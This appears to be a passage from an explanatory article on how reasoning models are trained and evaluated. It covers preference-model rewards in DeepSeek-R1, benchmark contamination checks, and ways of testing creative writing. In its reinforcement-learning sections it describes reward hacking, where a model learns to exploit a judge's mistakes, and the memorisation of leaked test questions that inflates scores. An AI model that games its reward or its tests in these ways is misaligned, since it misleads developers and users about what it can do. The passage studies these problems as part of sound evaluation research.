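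The main alternative is a preference model, which learns from pairs of replies to predict which one a judge would prefer. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek-V3 had compared each pair four times, with the replies in random order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing replies. They used the preference model's score as a reward for general requests, including creative writing, editing and role-play.

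DeepSeek tested R1 after each stage of training, which shows the effects of the different rewards. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard are collections of general requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the replies to them.

| Stage just completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, mainly on checked answers | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
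| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, including writing | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with preference rewards added | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

Training with rewards for checked answers raised the AIME score by 15 points and had mixed effects on the other two tests. The last training stage added 17 to 25 points on the general tests but less than 2 on the AIME.

The gains in the last stage may overstate how much people would prefer the new replies. DeepSeek-V3 chose the winning replies used to train the preference model, and its instructions followed the format ArenaHard uses for its judge. R1 was therefore trained on the preferences of a judge much like the one in the test. Neither benchmark is mainly about fiction or essays.

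In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena after an adjustment for style, but users had voted on requests of every kind, so the ranking gives only a general picture. When OpenAI compared o1-preview with GPT-4o, human raters strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some language tasks. Longer reasoning has not clearly helped fiction either, since readers' overall preference for GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's hardly changed when GPT-5 reasoned for longer.

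Training against a judge can also teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw the preference model's scores rise while R1's performance on programming contests fell, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage. A developer can run reinforcement learning on mathematics for thousands of updates because the answer key stays right however much the model changes. A preference model becomes less reliable as the language model learns to write text unlike the preference model's training examples.

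The advantage formula can magnify a judge's small errors. Suppose a judge gives four stories 7, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the last story has an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only correct answer in the mathematics example. Marks of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 would give it the same advantage. If the extra tenth of a point is random, its effects tend to cancel out over many stories, but if the judge consistently gives it for an additional metaphor, the model learns to add metaphors. Some algorithms, such as RLOO, subtract the average of the other rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small difference in marks has a small effect.

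LitBench suggests that a judge trained on readers' votes gives a much weaker signal than an answer key. If a model solves a mathematics problem 10% of the time, a checker with the answer key will almost always find a correct solution among 64 attempts. When the trained judge picked the best and worst of 64 stories, people preferred its best pick to its worst only 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning with that judge as the reward would push the model towards stories that many readers do not prefer.

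Developers can avoid needing a judge by training models on good examples. DeepSeek relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning for creative writing, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon achieved the 50-point gain with expert readers by fine-tuning GPT-4o on authors' books. But imitation needs suitable examples, and it lacks the checked reward that lets a model improve on its own best solutions.

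## Leaked test questions and practice for the test

A model may learn benchmark questions and their solutions during training, because many of them are on the web. Developers also train models on exercises that closely resemble the tests.

Suppose a test asks how many positive integers below 1000 are multiples of 7 but not of 5. A model may have memorised the answer, 114. It may have seen a near copy, such as the same question with a limit of 2000 and an answer of 228. Or it may have practised on thousands of other counting problems.

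Memorising an answer helps a model with only one question, while training on a near copy of a test question can teach it a method that works for a narrow group of questions. Practising the same kind of task is legitimate, and human contestants do it too. But it can make a model look more capable than one that has merely practised less.

Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's training data, so they have to infer from its answers whether it was trained on the test questions. The table shows what to expect from a model whose high score comes mainly from one of these causes.

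| Check | Memorised answers | Near copies | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test of equal difficulty | Score falls | Score falls, unless the new questions also have near copies | Score holds |
| Only the first part of each question | Model often completes the rest | Model usually fails | Model fails |
| Same questions with new numbers | Score falls | Score may hold | Score holds |
| Same practice for every model | Lead remains | Lead may remain | Lead shrinks |

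### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for leaks, and they commonly remove any text that shares long runs of words with a test question, but this filter misses reworded questions. "Among the numbers 1 to 999, how many does 7 divide but 5 does not?" has the same answer as the question above, but the two share no run of more than two words. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues on paraphrases that get past such filters, and a 2024 study by Matton and colleagues on leaks through datasets derived from benchmarks.

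Some developers now compare meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, including questions from GSM8K, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The check combined searches for exact matches and near duplicates with an assessment of meaning. It involved about 5 million pairs, far fewer than a similar search of a pretraining collection would. It covered only the new training tasks, not the text the underlying model had already learned from.

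### A school test rebuilt from scratch

Outsiders can write a new test of equal difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from AI. Other people then solved each problem, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. The checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers reduced the set from 2,108 problems to 1,205. The researchers initially kept the new test, GSM1k, private.

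The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.

The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. For a model that gets about 80% right, the gap between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance, though a drop of 2 or 3 could be. Almost all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

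Even models with inflated scores had learned to solve problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they have trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave GSM8K's test questions. Models that gave the questions higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a reward model, which may have passed on the solution methods without the questions. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained models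 on similar problems, or chose final versions by their benchmark scores.

### The 2024 AIME against newer contests

Annual contests provide new tests without the need to rebuild old ones. *MathArena* compared models' scores on the 2024 AIME, which was widely available online, with their scores on the 2025 AIME. It used human results to adjust for the possibility that one year's questions may be harder. For example, if contestants at a certain rank scored 50% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, a model that scored 40% in 2025 should have scored about 50% in 2024.

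Most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 contest than this adjustment predicts, and QwQ-Preview-32B did nearly 60 points better. The gap was much smaller on the HMMT, a less prominent contest that developers are less likely to have included in training data.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 30 questions each year. If the 2024 questions suited models better than people, every model's score would look inflated. The HMMT results make it less likely that a general difference between models and people is the explanation, but they can't rule out that the 2024 AIME was unusual. QwQ's 60 points are much harder to explain this way.

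If o1's score on the 2024 AIME was inflated by 10 to 20 points and GPT-4o's was not inflated, the inflation would account for a sixth to a third of o1's 62-point lead.

### Completing truncated questions

A lower score on a new test does not show what inflated the old one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorised questions by giving models only the beginning of each one. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the text, which does not mention 2^24, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

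The table shows how often three models completed a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC, the contests that lead to the AIME | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (2022) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

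Given an excerpt from a question, the Qwen models could complete the rest for many questions from popular older tests but for none from the two newest. The tests' age doesn't fully explain this, since the models also failed on nearly all the Minerva questions, which date from 2022. The results also depend on the length of the excerpt. Given 80% of each question, even Llama completed 10% of the 2025 AIME questions, probably because many AIME questions have similar endings.

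If a model completes a test question exactly, that is strong evidence that it saw the question in training, but not that it remembers the answer. When given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the questions correctly, about the same share as it completed exactly. It may have recalled the solutions, or recalled the questions and then solved them. The test therefore can't show how much lower the model's score would be if it had not seen the questions in training.

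Tu and colleagues ran a similar test, giving models only the first 80% of each question. Three Qwen models, including the newer Qwen3-14B, correctly answered 58% to 60% of the MATH-500 questions, but at most one of the 30 questions on the 2025 AIME. To check whether Qwen models are good at finishing questions in general, the researchers also used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The Qwen models completed 12% to 23% of these exactly and a Llama model completed 20%, so Qwen had no general advantage.

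This control is imperfect because mathematics questions follow more regular patterns than factual ones. The method can also miss near copies, because a model trained on a reworded question may be able to solve the original but not reproduce its wording.

### Why random rewards raised some scores

Memorised questions may explain why reinforcement learning can raise a model's test score even when the rewards are random. Wu and colleagues gave each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved noticeably on MATH-500, as other researchers had found, while a Llama model gained little or got worse.

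Much of Qwen's gain came from learning the format. The researchers had put the questions in a chat template, which lowered the model's score because it had no training in conversation. Reinforcement learning mostly restored the score the model could already get without the template.

Wu and colleagues also point to a feature of the training algorithm called clipping. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and limits further change once the ratio leaves a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, and clipping normally limits both movements. But a token with a probability of 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the upper limit, which is impossible. Clipping therefore limits only decreases in its probability, and the token tends to become more likely over many updates. A token that starts at 50% can hit a limit at either 40% or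 60%, so it has no such tendency.

Training with random rewards can raise the probability a model assigns to answers it was already likely to give. If the model has memorised the correct answers, its score rises even though the rewards contain no information about mathematics.

To test this explanation, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on 700 of them at a time, with either 5 or 10 steps each. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

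The experiment supports the explanation but does not prove that memorisation was necessary. Clipping favours any likely token, whether the model remembers the answer or can work it out. Typical token probabilities on the 10-step problems were only about 50%, so random rewards should have had little effect there even if memorisation was irrelevant. New contest problems that the model already solved with confidence would have been a better control. Whatever the mechanism, a Qwen2.5 model's gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a training method teaches reasoning.

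### Altered problems

Evaluators can also change a familiar question so that the memorised answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues, who turned benchmark questions into programs that generate new numbers each time. The results suggested substantial contamination of MATH, even among leading models. But new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a model that learned the method from a near copy of the question may still pass.

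*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K and applies one of nine changes to the rules of arithmetic, such as treating + as ×, so that 123 + 10 becomes 1,230. A model that ignores the new rule still scores about 20%, because some answers stay the same.

When the researchers gave examples without stating the rule, GPT-5 scored 74% with eight examples and 88% with 512, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 41% and 51%. Models often fell back on ordinary arithmetic, especially when they had few examples. When the researchers explained the rule, Qwen2.5-72B scored 82% with no examples, so its main difficulty was working out the rule, which is a different skill from solving GSM8K problems. A low score on this test shows that a model has trouble setting aside familiar arithmetic, but not that it has seen the benchmark.

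### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, dealt with unequal practice by giving every model the same extra training before the test. They evaluated 56 pretrained models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and compared models from before November 2023 with later ones. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining.

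Newer models might do better simply because developers used more computation, so the researchers fitted the formula

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is training computation, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point on the logarithmic scale at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

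The researchers then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. After this training, the newer models no longer had a statistically significant lead on either test. The older models had improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

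Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the original lead, because they should have kept the newer models ahead after the practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked this using two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models had no significant lead on these in their usual form, which doesn't list the options in the question and scores a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability. When the researchers listed the options as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Removing the list from MMLU's questions also removed their lead. Their advantage on MMLU therefore came mainly from being better at multiple-choice questions, not from greater knowledge.

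The practice also made abilities emerge in smaller models. Without it, the older models' MMLU scores stayed near chance until training computation reached about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a seventeenth as much. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Changing the metric to the Brier score had not smoothed the sharp rise in MMLU scores. Part of the apparent sudden gain in knowledge was therefore a gain in handling the test's format.

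A model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics problems may be better at word problems, so the 19-point lead on GSM8K can reflect a real skill. But the lead is poor evidence that newer models reason better in general, or that developers have found much more efficient ways to train them. After equal practice, the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of computation was only a sixth as large as before. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to better training text may also come from practice for the benchmarks.

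The main experiment covered pretrained models from 2024 or earlier, so it does not show how much of the later gains by reasoning models came from practice. More recently, Dekoninck and colleagues generated almost 6,000 questions from old research papers, using the procedures behind ArXivMath and BrokenArXiv. They trained a small Qwen model on a larger model's answers to these questions, and the small model's score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. The gains may come partly from imitating a stronger model, but they did not require training on any of the test questions.

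*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving every model the same training before each benchmark by default. This requires suitable practice material, extra computation and access to the models' weights.

### What new contests rule out

If a contest takes place after a model's release, the model cannot have memorised the official questions. Models still show large gains in mathematics on such contests. For example, DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 41 points on the 2024 AIME and by 53 on the 2025 contest, which took place after R1's training. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 earned full marks at an IMO held two months after its knowledge cutoff.

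Dekoninck and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with their monthly questions from research papers. They report that a model's scores are almost always very consistent between editions from before and after its release. A single comparison is hard to interpret because each edition has only about 50 questions. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on ArXivMath fell from 64% in September to 46% in October, while four other models lost between 1 and 7 points. The standard error of a change like this is about 10 points, so much of Kimi's fall could be chance.

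Problems in new contests can still be near copies of older ones. *MathArena* used an AI search tool to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems, and found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. These were mostly easier problems that strong models would probably have solved anyway. Even if R1 solved all eight AIME problems only because it had seen near copies, its 75% score on AIME would mean that it solved about two-thirds of the other 22.

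Models can also practice for new contests, because contest problems draw on a limited set of techniques and models can train on huge collections of past problems. High marks on a new contest show that a model can apply these techniques to problems it has not seen, but not how well it would do at other kinds of mathematics. Questions based on recently settled open problems test that better, provided the model's training ended before anyone published the answer.

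### The equivalent for stories and essays

A story prompt has no single answer to leak, but a model could still reproduce a published story or reuse its plot with new names. A developer who knew the 32 prompts of Creative Writing v3 could also generate thousands of stories for each and train a model on the ones preferred by a judge similar to the benchmark's.

Practice can greatly improve a model's results on fiction tests. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reported a 50-point gain with expert readers after fine-tuning GPT-4o on authors' books. They left out the passages it had to imitate, so the gain reflects practice rather than memorisation. It is unclear whether the model also improved at other kinds of fiction.

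An evaluator could test for practice on particular prompts by writing new prompts of the same kind and having readers compare an older and a newer model on both sets. Suppose the newer model wins 65% of comparisons on the public prompts but only 57% on the new ones. Its lead would shrink from about 110 Elo points to about 50. With 1,000 independent comparisons for each set, the 8-point difference would be nearly four times its standard error. With 100 for each set, it could easily be due to chance.

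An evaluator could also use truncation to detect memorised stories, by giving a model the first half of a published story and checking whether it reproduces the second half. This would miss a borrowed plot retold in new words, so the evaluator would also have to compare the outlines of the model's stories with those of existing ones. To separate the effects of practice from other improvements, researchers could train an older and a newer model on the same collection of stories before comparing them.

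Practice for essay exams is harder to detect with new questions, because the habits a model has practiced also work on them. A model may learn from published marking schemes to state a thesis, raise an objection and answer it, without making stronger arguments. An evaluator could change the task, for example by asking for a reply to an article published that week, and have markers judge only whether the reply finds the article's weakest point.
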